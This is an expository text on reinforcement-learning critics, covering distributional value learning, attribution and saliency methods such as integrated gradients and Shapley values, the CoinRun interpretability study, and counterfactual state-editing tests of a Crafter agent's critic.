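*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a simple learning rule for a population of units that each make their own prediction. Each unit has one learning rate for positive TD errors and another for negative ones. In state C, an optimistic unit that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 0.93, and a pessimistic unit that learns three times as fast from negative errors settles at 0.59. In state B, all units settle at 0.81. A reward of 0.85 in state C would produce a negative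 error in the optimistic unit and a positive error in the pessimistic one.

Dopamine neurons appear to signal something like a TD error, so the distributional theory predicts that different neurons will respond differently to the same reward. Dabney and other researchers tested this in mice in a 2020 paper and reported dopamine neurons with different degrees of optimism. *Learning to Play* (2026) summarizes the result as a correspondence between distributional algorithms and dopamine in mice, and treats as a hypothesis the idea that the brain represents future rewards as a distribution. The neuroscience introduction also says only that distributional learning "could underlie" value learning in biological circuits, and cites further studies by Lowet and others (2020) and Sousa and others (2023). Variation among neurons is necessary for such a code, but it doesn't prove that other parts of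 the brain use it to recover a distribution.

Recovering a distribution from expectiles is also harder than it looks, because an expectile is not a possible return. If we treat the three expectiles of state C as equally likely returns, the variance falls from 0.154 to 0.02. Rowland and colleagues found that an algorithm that makes this mistake at every update soon predicts a single return with certainty. They instead find a distribution that has the learned expectiles and bootstrap from it.

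### Why predicting a distribution helps training

On 57 Atari games, Dabney and colleagues report median scores of 79% of human level for DQN, 178% for C51 and 211% for their quantile method. The gap was puzzling because all three agents choose the action with the highest predicted mean return. Bellemare and colleagues suggested several explanations, including that the probabilities give the network more to predict and that cross-entropy is easier to minimize. A related reason, given in the neuroscience introduction, is that ordinary training only has to separate states with different means, while distributional training also has to separate states like B and C.

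*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) compares an ordinary learner with a distributional learner given the same experience. When the distributions are stored in a table, a distributional update can move a state's distribution a fraction α of the way toward its target. The distribution's mean then moves the same fraction of the way toward the target's mean, as in ordinary TD learning, so the two learners have the same means after every step and choose the same actions. Lyle and colleagues proved that this also holds for some updates with linear features, but that it can fail for nonlinear networks.

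Their experiments supported this. On two classic control tasks with fixed features, DQN learned faster than C51, and the distributional methods' performance dropped more when there were few features. With a small neural network, C51 generally learned faster, although both eventually reached the same performance. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how the loss trains the network's layers rather than on better estimates of the mean.

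In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) kept the categorical output and cross-entropy loss but built the target from a single number, the ordinary TD target. Their best method, HL-Gauss, spreads that number over about six neighbouring atoms in a bell curve. HL-Gauss beat C51 on 60 Atari games, although it does not model the return distribution. A categorical output trained with the usual squared error brought no gain, so cross-entropy appears to be responsible for the improvement. HL-Gauss lost its advantage over squared error when the games no longer repeated actions at random, which suggests that it helps mainly with noisy targets.

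Most later comparisons also favour explanations based on the loss:

- Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *XQC*, measured the curvature of the critic's loss during training on a simulated dog. Cross-entropy gave a much more even curvature than squared error, which makes gradient descent easier. They also prove that the gradient with respect to the network's outputs can never exceed √2, while for squared error it has no limit.
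- Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, show in theory that the mean absolute error of a critic is a better guide to the quality of the resulting policy than its mean squared error, and that cross-entropy is better aligned with the absolute error. Their experiments cover only linear methods.
- *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that squared error matched or beat three distributional methods early in training, when an agent learned small corrections to an existing policy.

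Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, ran perhaps the cleanest test of whether agents benefit from learning the distribution of returns. Their critics turn a random number into a value estimate over several small steps. They trained the same network with two targets, one based on the mean return from the next state and one based on samples from its return distribution. On four simulated tasks, agents trained with the mean target succeeded 52%, 86%, 72% and 94% of the time, and those trained with the distributional target succeeded 30%, 74%, 72% and 94% of the time. The distributional critics learned a wider spread of returns, but this did not improve the agents' performance.

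Some researchers still use the distribution as a training signal. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats a single-number critic as an information bottleneck for a complex actor. The survey adds that distributional critics of this type remain largely untested with agents that learn from their own ongoing experience. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two recent agents, SimbaV2 and BRC, whose critics use C51 targets.

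A critic that outputs a histogram may therefore not be predicting the distribution of returns, so interpreting the histogram's shape requires knowing which target the critic learned from. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses HL-Gauss for the critic of a language model and passes only the mean to the actor's training. Suppose a state always leads to state C, with no reward on the way and γ = 0.9. The true return is 0.9 or 0, and a C51 critic with enough atoms would show two peaks. An HL-Gauss critic would show one hump around 0.73, because its target contains only the discounted mean of C. The designer chose the width of that hump. In C itself, the same critic would show two humps, because the sampled rewards are 1 or 0.

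## Attributing a value estimate to parts of the observation

A critic that predicts components, time steps or a whole distribution gives a more detailed forecast, but doesn't show which parts of the observation the forecast depends on. Attribution methods look for these parts among the pixels of an image or the units of a hidden layer, and usually display the result as a saliency map. The result depends on several choices that the map doesn't show.

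### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the estimate would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contains an early example. Its Q-network computes the value of the state and the advantages of the actions in two separate streams. In a driving game, the value stream's gradients were concentrated on the road, particularly near the horizon, where new cars appear.

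A gradient only describes very small changes. Suppose a critic reads two detectors, c for a coin and b for a buzzsaw, which each range from 0 to 1, and outputs

V = 0.6 + 0.3 × min(1, 2c) − 0.09b

When both detectors are at 1, the estimate is 0.81. The coin term reaches its maximum at c = 0.5, so at c = 1 a slight change in c has no effect and the gradient with respect to c is 0. A gradient map would highlight only the buzzsaw, although the coin adds 0.3 to the estimate.

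Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and the method moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x. The attribution to input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂V(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of c = b = 0, the coin's gradient is 0.6 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the coin gets +0.3. The buzzsaw gets −0.09. These sum to 0.21, the estimate of 0.81 minus the baseline's estimate of 0.6. The attributions always sum to V(x) − V(x′), a property called completeness. They explain a difference between two estimates, and the baseline determines which difference that is. If the baseline already contains the coin (c = 1, b = 0), the coin gets 0 and the buzzsaw still gets −0.09.

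*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that most networks have a baseline with an output near zero. That suits an image classifier, where a score near zero means the network has not recognized the object. For a critic, zero is an ordinary value estimate, and in a game with many penalties it may be a favorable one. An average situation is often a more useful baseline. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that an input feature equal to its baseline always gets an attribution of 0, so with a black baseline, a black obstacle is missing from the attribution map. The paper suggests that there may be no baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data.

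The axioms behind integrated gradients do not determine which baseline to use either. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is the only method with its properties. They prove uniqueness under other sets of axioms, but these take the baseline as given.

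Reward shaping also changes the attribution map. If the designer shapes the reward with the potential Φ = 0.3 × min(1, 2c), an accurate critic outputs V − Φ, and the coin's attribution falls from 0.3 to 0, although the best policy stays the same. The potential cancels out of the advantages, which is one reason to attribute advantages instead of values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 proposal by Yan and others to measure how changes to the input affect the advantage instead of V or Q.

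### Attribution from a hidden layer

A pixel map shows where something influenced the estimate, but not what it was. When a buzzsaw is next to a wall, a bright patch over the buzzsaw could come from the buzzsaw or the wall. The hidden layers of a convolutional network separate the two, because each layer consists of many grids, called channels, that each respond to their own pattern at every position in the image.

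To attribute from a hidden layer, we write the critic as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A computes the activations of the chosen layer and F is the rest of the network. With a baseline of zero activations, the attribution is

∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα ⊙ A(x)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This gives one number for each channel at each position, and the numbers add up to V(x) − F(0). The map can then use a different colour for each channel. The drawback is that someone has to work out what each channel responds to.

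### A critic trained on CoinRun

In 2020, OpenAI researchers used this method to study an agent for CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end. The agent had no memory and saw one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time, with the character's speed drawn in a corner. One network with five convolutional layers fed both the policy and the value estimate, and the researchers trained it with PPO for about 2 billion steps.

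The coin is the only reward and γ is 0.999, so the value estimate, as a share of that reward, is the chance of reaching the coin, reduced by 0.1% for each step it will take. An estimate of 95% could mean a 5% risk of failure with little delay, or certain success in 51 steps.

The researchers computed value attributions at the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, for a few thousand observations. They arranged these in a table with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. Then they applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table as the product of two much thinner tables without negative entries. This approximates each row as a sum of a few recurring patterns that can't cancel each other. Since the method can't handle negative numbers, they put the positive and negative parts of the attributions in separate rows. Most of the resulting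 patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel, and the researchers named them after the image patches that activated them most strongly.

They displayed positive attributions as good news and negative ones as bad news. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. In one image, ten combinations of position and channel made up more than 80% of the total attribution. But the buzzsaw feature had both positive and negative attributions in neighbouring positions. The researchers' best guess was that correlated objects can share credit in arbitrary ways. If a coin and a long wall always appear together and should raise the estimate by 2 points, the network can give 1 point to each, or 3 to the coin and −1 to the wall. (Correlations like this also matter for CoinRun agents that pursue the wrong goal, which a later section covers.)

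The researchers looked for errors at steps with unusually high or low advantage estimates. In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The map attributed the jump to the coin feature, which a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent, in gray-blue against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. These explanations are plausible but less certain than those for ordinary frames. In the buzzsaw case, most features had large attributions of both signs, and the named features often don't account for a significant part of the attribution when the network's outputs are extreme.

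The researchers ran a stronger test by changing the network. If v is the direction in the layer's activations that represents buzzsaws, the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes that direction and leaves all directions orthogonal to it unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the rest of the network could not use the buzzsaw feature. They did the same for enemies moving left, and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

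| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The damage was mostly confined to the intended hazard, which is good evidence that the features carry the information their names suggest and that the policy uses it. But the edited agent avoided many more buzzsaws than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. The test also isn't evidence for the sizes or signs in the value maps, because the edit affected the policy and the value estimate together.

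### Why varied training may make critics easier to read

Only the third layer had features that were easy to name. The researchers noticed that this layer deals with objects and their locations, which CoinRun also randomizes. They proposed the diversity hypothesis: networks tend to learn features that people can interpret at some level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. Without that variety, a network can do well by memorizing, so training doesn't push it to learn general features.

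To test this, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers independently judged eight features of each agent on whether the feature responded consistently to the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table averages over the two agents and, for the feature judgments, over the two researchers.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
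|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is clear, but the scoring was subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They did not see the number of training levels while scoring, but they could partly guess it from the value curves. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

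The value estimates of an agent trained on only 100 levels rose smoothly as it approached the coin, which suggests that the critic had memorized how many steps were left in each level. A critic that outputs 0.999ᵏ when k steps remain would be accurate on its training levels, where these agents almost always succeeded, so comparing its estimates with measured returns on those levels would not reveal the problem. The attributions did reveal a problem, because they highlighted irrelevant background objects.

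### Three questions with different answers

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, are another way to divide an output. They treat the features of a state as players and ask what each one adds as the features become known one after another. With n features, feature i gets

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where C runs over all sets of features that don't include i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. This equals the average change when feature i becomes known, over all possible orders. The Shapley values add up to the output with all features known minus the output with none, so the baseline here is the state of knowing nothing.

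Everything depends on what v measures. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier researchers had applied a standard software package to value functions and policies without working out what the results meant. In a longer paper, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three questions:

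- Prediction: how does each feature affect the value estimate? Here v(C) is the average estimate over the states the agent visits that share the features in C.
- Behaviour: how does each feature affect the probability of an action? Here v(C) is the average probability over the same states.
- Outcome: how does each feature affect the return the agent actually gets? Here v(C) is the expected return if the agent acts on that averaged policy in the state in question and normally everywhere else.

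In their example, a car follows road signs that each show a direction and a distance. It turns right at the first sign (right, 10 miles) and left at the second (left, 2 miles). Each action gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the states at the two signs have values 8 and 9. Turning left at the first sign would have been just as quick, but turning right at the second ends the episode before the car arrives.

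| Question | First sign: total to divide | Direction / distance | Second sign: total to divide | Direction / distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 8 − 8.5 = −0.5 | −0.25 / −0.25 | 9 − 8.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Behaviour (chosen turn) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Outcome | 8 − 8 = 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 2.5 / 2.5 |

At the first sign, the features lower the value estimate, favour turning right, and have no effect on the return. These findings are all correct because they concern different quantities.

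Tic-tac-toe is a more extreme case. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so every state has a value of 0 and every feature contributes 0 to the estimate. Someone who looked only at the critic would therefore conclude that nothing on the board mattered, even when the opponent has two marks in a row and the player must block to avoid losing. An outcome explanation gives the squares with those two marks the most credit.

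A part of the observation can also improve the agent's return while lowering its value estimate. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent learned that one of its two letters was in the right place. This clue helped it choose its next guess and improved its return, but lowered the value estimate because it left two possible codes, whereas a score of zero would have left only one.

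Similar confusions arise with images. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) notes that each output of an agent like DQN combines the value of the state with the value of the action. A pixel that raises all outputs equally affects the value estimate but not the choice of action. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that moves right either to catch one ball or to avoid another. A map that explains only the action would look the same in both tasks. Yang, Wang and colleagues instead train a second network to find a mask for the image that lets the agent get the same reward when it sees only the masked image.

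### Inputs the agent could never see

Many attribution methods feed the critic inputs that the game cannot produce. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) blurs a small region of the screen and measures the squared change in the critic's output, and separately in the policy's. Because the change is squared, the map does not show whether blurring a region raised or lowered the value estimate. Integrated gradients computes gradients at dimmed images, or at scaled-down activations that perhaps no observation would cause. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen object that a network's output may not be meaningful on such inputs.

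One response is to average only over states the agent visits, as Beechey and colleagues do, but this can give credit to inputs the critic ignores. Suppose the critic for the car reads only the distance. At the first sign, direction still gets half the credit, −0.25, because a right-pointing sign always appears with 10 miles. If we instead combine directions and distances freely, direction gets 0 and distance gets −0.5, which describes the critic correctly but requires running it on a "right, 2 miles" sign that the car never meets. The first approach describes how informative the features are about the estimate, while the second describes what the network computes from them. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first, since most networks use all their inputs to some degree, but say that the choice may depend on the user.

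Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate them. In a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values, the mean squared errors were below 0.01. The method also converged in a game with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but nobody can check those explanations against exact values, and the training loss measures only how closely one network agrees with another.

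They also tried to keep explanations of the value estimate up to date while the agent was still learning. With one or two updates to the explanation networks per policy update, the errors rose sharply when the agent improved quickly, but with 10 or 50 updates they stayed fairly low. Readers couldn't tell from a map alone whether the explainer had fallen behind the critic.

### Maps that nobody tests

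The most serious objection to saliency maps is that researchers rarely test the claims they base on them. Atrey and colleagues found 46 such claims about agents in a survey of 90 papers. Researchers used the map to explain the agent's behaviour in 40 of these claims, but only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

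Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the game. They examined the popular claim that agents playing the Atari game Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. In one frame, the map highlighted the tunnel, but when they changed the game state to move the tunnel, the highlight did not follow it in the same way.

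Huber and colleagues compared five methods of producing saliency maps on four Atari games, using two tests that take less work to run. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't reflect what the network learned. The second removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how quickly the output changes. A map can pass both tests and still mislead a person about why those pixels matter, because neither test involves objects or events in the game.

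In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained PPO agents to find food in a simulated field, with a reward on each frame equal to how full the agent was. Integrated gradients on the critic's output highlighted several food objects at once. They then tried to predict the value estimate from the agent's fullness and the time until its next meal. These explained about three quarters of the variation for agents without memory that received fullness as an input. They explained less for agents with memory, so those critics seemed to track something else as well. A map of the image could not have shown this, because neither fullness nor memory appears in the image.

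### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use attributions as measurements or training signals instead of as explanations of single decisions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how saliency maps change during training, using a method that passes an output backwards through the network layer by layer. It found only two earlier studies that had analysed such maps quantitatively and systematically. In one, the maps of PPO agents for Atari games gradually came to resemble human gaze, and agents whose maps did so tended to play better.

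*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the gradient of a value built from successor features, Q = ψ·z, with respect to the pixels. It keeps the pixels with the largest gradients, masks the rest, and uses the result to train the network's visual layers. Because this saliency map affects what the network learns, a misleading map could make the agent perform worse as well as mislead people who use the map to interpret it.

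*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the hidden layers of language models. It attributes the expected reward of a model's answers, such as the chance that they are correct, instead of a critic's prediction of that reward, so it is closer to Beechey and colleagues' outcome question than to their prediction question. Correctness is not differentiable, so the method estimates the gradient of expected reward from sampled answers, as policy-gradient training does. The baseline is either zero or the average activation, and the paper's intervention results suggest that the choice makes little difference.

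## Testing a critic with altered states and concepts

Editing a state shows how a feature affects a critic's value estimate more directly than an attribution map does. An attribution map can highlight a diamond without showing whether the estimate would fall if the diamond disappeared, or whether the estimate depends on the agent having a tool to mine it. A counterfactual state is a copy of an observed state with only one thing changed. The network's weights stay the same, so any difference between the two estimates comes from the edit.

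A difference is hard to interpret without a prediction that it could contradict. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, therefore set an expected ordering in advance:

1. Choose real states with some property, such as the agent being about to mine a diamond.
2. Make edited copies of each state.
3. Use the rules of the game to rank the copies by the value they should have.
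4. Run the critic on all the copies, and count a success if the estimates come out in the expected order.

The baseline for the success rate is chance. If the estimates were in random order, a test in which one state must rank above three others would succeed one time in four, and a comparison of two states would succeed half the time.

### Experiments in Crafter

Naderi and colleagues studied an agent for Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures on a new map in every episode. There are 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe, and each gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it in an episode. The agent also receives +0.1 for each point of health it gains and −0.1 for each point it loses. Health starts to fall when food, water or energy runs out, and the episode ends when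 health reaches zero.

The researchers used a fast reimplementation of the game from *Craftax* (2024), which can supply the observation as 1,345 numbers instead of an image. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists what the numbers represent: the surrounding 7 × 9 tiles, the inventory, the agent's health, food, drink and energy, the direction it faces, the light level and whether it is asleep. This allows exact edits, such as removing a pickaxe by changing one number.

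The agent trained with PPO for 100 billion steps, using a discount factor of 0.99. Naderi and colleagues examined the version saved at 10 billion steps, when improvement had begun to slow, and recorded 10,000 new episodes with it. It completed most achievements in nearly every episode but collected a diamond in only 35.0% of them.

Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent faced a diamond, had the pickaxe and was about to collect its first diamond. They made copies without the diamond, without the pickaxe and without either. The critic's value estimate was highest for the original in 95.61% of cases. They left out 21 states in which the agent had the materials for another pickaxe, because the critic might then predict rewards for both the pickaxe and the diamond. The table shows this test and the others.

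| Expected result | States | Success | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe beats the other three combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe beats the other three combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant beats unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Late inventory lowers the estimate in both an early and a late state | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25–50% |
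| Visible water adds most when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
| A visible cow adds most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |

The inventory test has two conditions, so the baseline is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always agree. In the water and food tests, a particular one of four differences must be the largest and also positive. The chance of this is 15/64, or about 23%, if each difference is independently as likely to be positive as negative. All six success rates are far above these baselines, but they come from a single training run.

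For the water test, the researchers took states five steps before the agent's drink level rose and made eight versions of each, with health at 2 or 9, drink at 0 or 9, and the visible water either present or replaced by grass. Thirst changed the effect of water on the critic's value estimate more reliably than health did. Water added more to the estimate at drink 0 than at drink 9 in 98.47% of the low-health cases. With drink at 0, it added more at low health than at full health in 85.63% of cases.

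The expected orderings come from the rules of the game instead of measured returns, so some of these failures may not be errors by the critic. Losing a point of health reduces the reward by 0.1 at any health level, and low health matters mainly because death cuts off future rewards. When few rewards are left, dying changes the return little, so the expected ordering may be wrong. Monte Carlo values for the edited states would show which failures are real.

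### Why the estimate falls as the agent succeeds

In one episode that Naderi and colleagues plotted, the critic's estimate started high and fell as the agent completed achievements. It was close to zero by step 300 and rose briefly when the agent found a diamond at about step 610. Each achievement gives a reward only once, so each success leaves less reward to collect. The rest of the decline comes from discounting. At step 300 the diamond was 310 steps away, so even a guaranteed reward of 1 would add only 0.99³¹⁰ ≈ 0.04 to the value. At the start of an episode, 22 achievements arriving ten steps apart would give a value of about 8.4.

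The agent has no memory, and its observation doesn't list completed achievements, so the critic needs another clue to how much reward remains, which the inventory provides. When the researchers added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe one after another to a state with an empty inventory, the critic's estimate generally fell. For the test in the table, they swapped the inventories of two states from each episode, one 20% of the way through and one 80%.

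A full inventory doesn't make the agent worse off, but it usually means the agent can no longer earn the rewards for collecting those items. After an edit removes a pickaxe, the critic receives the same input as if the agent had never made one, so its estimate can include a reward the agent has already received. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the general formula: when a network treats several states as the same, its value for them is the average of their true values, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. An accurate critic can therefore give an edited state the wrong value.

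This also limits which rules the method can test. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, but the critic typically gives a state with stone and a wood pickaxe a lower estimate than the same state without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory effect. The lower estimate may be correct, because an agent without a wood pickaxe usually still has many achievements to unlock.

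### Ending episodes in lava

The agent ended 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes by entering lava, which kills it without any negative reward. It did so in 78.0% of the episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% of the others. In the last state before the lava, the agent had full health 57.2% of the time, but its food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, so it would probably have started losing health soon.

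Finite reward and discounting explain this as well. Once the achievements are gone, the only positive rewards left come from recovering lost health, and a loss always comes before its recovery. A point of health lost now and recovered ten steps later gives −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.01. A state with only such losses ahead has a negative value, while the end of the episode has a value of 0. An uncollected diamond may not change this. If staying alive brings a discounted health penalty of 0.05, a diamond the agent is certain to collect outweighs that penalty only if it is less than about 300 steps away.

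Training then reinforces entering lava. If the critic's estimate is −0.05 and the agent enters lava, the TD error is 0 + 0 − (−0.05) = +0.05, and PPO makes the action more probable. The estimate was negative in 71.84% of the states just before lava. In the remaining 28%, the agent may have entered by accident. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative estimates "depressed", but the discounted sum of rewards is enough to explain the behaviour.

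*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this result for an idealized agent that knows its environment. The agent seeks certain immediate death if all rewards are negative and avoids it if none are. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) makes the related point that the standard practice of setting the value after termination to zero encourages ending the episode when rewards are always negative and discourages it when they are always positive.

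Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with an extra penalty of 2 for dying. This agent loses 2 immediately if it enters lava. If it instead starves to death 100 steps later, it loses at most 0.9 for health and 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73 for the death, so staying alive is better even with no prospect of reward. It stopped using lava to end its episodes and did much better on the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. The explanation is convincing, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the comparison uses one run of each agent, with different learning-rate schedules.

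### Does the critic contain a world model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, meaning that it has internalized the environment's dynamics by learning to predict returns. To judge this conclusion, we need to know what else could produce the same orderings.

The plant test requires the least. The critic only has to have learned that a certain tile comes just before a reward. The inventory test only requires a link between a full inventory and low returns. Even the diamond test doesn't strictly require the critic to combine two inputs. Suppose its estimate is 0.2, plus 0.3 if it sees a diamond and 0.1 if the agent has an iron pickaxe. The four estimates are then 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original state wins. The size of the interaction between the inputs is

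V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(diamond, no pickaxe) − V(no diamond, pickaxe) + V(no diamond, no pickaxe)

which is zero in this example. The real critic probably does have a positive interaction, because tools generally lower its estimates. If the pickaxe subtracted 0.1 instead of adding it, and nothing interacted, the state with a diamond and no pickaxe would win by 0.5 to 0.4.

The water and food tests do require the critic to capture interactions. If the effects of water, thirst and health were additive, water would add the same amount in every condition. But a critic can learn an interaction from returns without representing the rule behind it. All the diamond states were one step before the reward, so the critic could pass by recognizing a familiar combination. The ordering for each achievement also became reliable when the agent began to collect it, as we would expect if the critic learned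 from the reward. Correct orderings before the agent's first diamond would be stronger evidence of a model. So would correct orderings when the diamond is several moves away and the edit opens or blocks the path. Naderi and colleagues note that their diamond test does not cover whether distant diamonds can be reached.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose stricter criteria. A hidden layer contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover a simplified state of the world from it. The model is "learned" if an equally simple function can't recover that state from the input, "emergent" if it can't be recovered from the output either, and "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output. In Crafter, the diamond and the pickaxe are already entries in the input, so a hidden layer's representation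 of them would not count as learned. The Crafter experiments also edited only the input, so they can't show what the hidden layers represent. Li and colleagues' definition covers only the state of the world, not the effects of actions.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) answers much of the mathematical question of whether values determine an environment's dynamics. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, the best value of a square d steps from the goal is γᵈ. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the values can't show which of them an action leads to. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* avoids this problem by assuming that no two states share a value, which is a strong assumption given the five states with a value of 0.81. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in finite environments with random transitions, action values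 for as many goals as there are states are enough to determine the dynamics for almost all reward functions. With a single reward function, some environments remain ambiguous even if we know the action values for every policy and every discount. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly concludes that fully determining the dynamics from behaviour requires the optimal policy for multiple goals.

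Letcher and colleagues also extracted dynamics from trained agents. Their method, P-learning, keeps the action values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the Bellman equation is satisfied. They trained an agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The extracted model's normalized squared error was 0.00012, although the action values had an error of 0.57. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on new goals, including reaching a target velocity, which the original agent had never trained to do.

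This is good evidence that a critic trained on several goals can encode dynamics. But the Crafter critic estimates state values for one reward function, and its agent sees only part of the world. Letcher and colleagues exclude partially observable environments and agents without action values, so their result doesn't cover this critic. The safest conclusion is that its estimates reflect several consequences of the rules. The evidence doesn't establish that it can predict what happens next.

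### Edited states that never occur in play

An edited state, like the inputs behind some attribution maps, may be one the agent could never encounter, so the critic's estimate for it may mean little. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how an agent's own policy makes this worse. In the paper's maze, a signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals is correct. A trained agent takes a different path for each signal, so it can forget the signal and rely on its location. When the researchers added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, performance dropped.

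Suau's later paper describes a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other that gives a reward only if the agent has the key. The agent starts partway along, goes back for the key and then heads for the door, so it always has the key once it is past its starting point. Beyond that point, a critic could use only the agent's location and still be accurate on every visited state. Deleting the key from the agent's state near the door would then not change the critic's estimate. This edit would correctly reveal that the critic ignores the key, but the critic's estimates would stay accurate until something pushed the agent off its usual path.

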